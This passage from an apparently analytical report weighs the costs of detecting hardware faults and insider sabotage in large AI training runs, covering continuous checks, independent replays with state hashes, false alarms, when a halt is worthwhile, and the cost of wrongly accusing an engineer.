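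Developers can't always make up lost time by renting more GPUs. SemiAnalysis reported that by the spring of 2026, customers had already booked all the GPU capacity due to come online before August or September. When it asked providers for as few as 64 H100 or H200 GPUs, half had none left. A developer that lost a week in such a market might be unable to catch up at any reasonable price.

### Comparing damage with the cost of checks

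Continuous checks cost less than a long halt but more than a single fault. At the 0.86% overhead that ByteDance measured in production, AEGIS would cost $291,000 in the example run. If the run lost 35 steps to each of the seven expected hardware incidents, preventing all of them would save only $17,000.

The checks use the equivalent of about 12 hours of idle time on the whole cluster, so they're worth running if they shorten diagnosis by half a day per run. That should be easy to achieve, since ByteDance's engineers used to spend days or weeks on some of these faults. Altenbernd and colleagues also point out that the overhead of detection is fixed and predictable, whereas the damage from an undetected fault can grow as training continues.

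AEGIS would miss tampering with shared code, so the developer also needs replays by an independent auditor with trusted code. Repeating 1% of the example run would cost $338,000, which is worth spending against a 10% slowdown alone only if the chance of such an attack is at least one in ten. If tampering affects every step, repeating ten steps would be enough, as long as the training system had recorded a hash of the model and optimizer state before and after them. Those ten steps would cost about $650 in compute, plus the work of setting up separate machines. Counting only the compute, the replay is worthwhile if the chance of a 10% slowdown is more than about one in 5,000.

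Only brief attacks require larger samples, so it makes sense for a developer to start with a few short replays at random times and repeat more of the run if one of them fails.

### The cost of false suspicion

A false alarm costs almost nothing if the response is automatic and small. Repeating one step of the example run takes 28 GPU-hours, or $65. In tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, more sensitive settings caught more of the injected faults but caused more unnecessary repeats of steps. The setting they chose for their main experiments raised no false alarms in fault-free runs.

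If the system repeated 0.25% of steps, as Google's did while training Gemini 2.5, the repeats would cost $85,000 in the example run. Most of them would probably reveal no hardware fault.

Removing a healthy machine is also cheap if a replacement is ready. SemiAnalysis reports that experienced providers keep 2% to 6% of their machines as spares. For a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that is 200 to 600 GPUs, which would cost $0.7 million to $2.0 million over 60 days. The developer needs spares for ordinary failures anyway, so false alarms add to this cost only if they use up the spares.

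Stopping the whole run for a week on suspicion of sabotage would cost $11.3 million at the assumed value of a day, while a 10% slowdown costs $3.4 million. Even a developer certain of the slowdown shouldn't stop for a week to investigate it. It would do better to let training continue while a few people read the recent code changes and repeat some steps on separate machines.

A halt makes sense when sabotage could leave the finished model useless. Replacing the model would take $33.8 million in compute and another 60 days, for a total cost of $93.8 million. If a week's halt were sure to prevent this, it would be worthwhile once the chance of such sabotage exceeded 12%. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, five bad weeks in a row raised the probability of sabotage to only 1.9%, while a code change that nobody admitted making raised it to 66%. On those numbers, the developer should keep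 training through the bad weeks and stop when it finds the code change.

An attacker could also cause delay by leaving obvious signs of tampering in a sound run, which could halt it for longer than real tampering would. A developer with trusted copies of its code and checkpoints could quickly rule out damage and restart, even if it never found out who left the signs.

The harm from accusing the wrong person is harder to calculate. The developer loses an engineer, perhaps one who knows the run well, and the real cause of the problem remains. Colleagues who saw this might also hesitate to report the next anomaly on their own shift, and a fault reported a day late on this cluster can waste another $564,000 of training.
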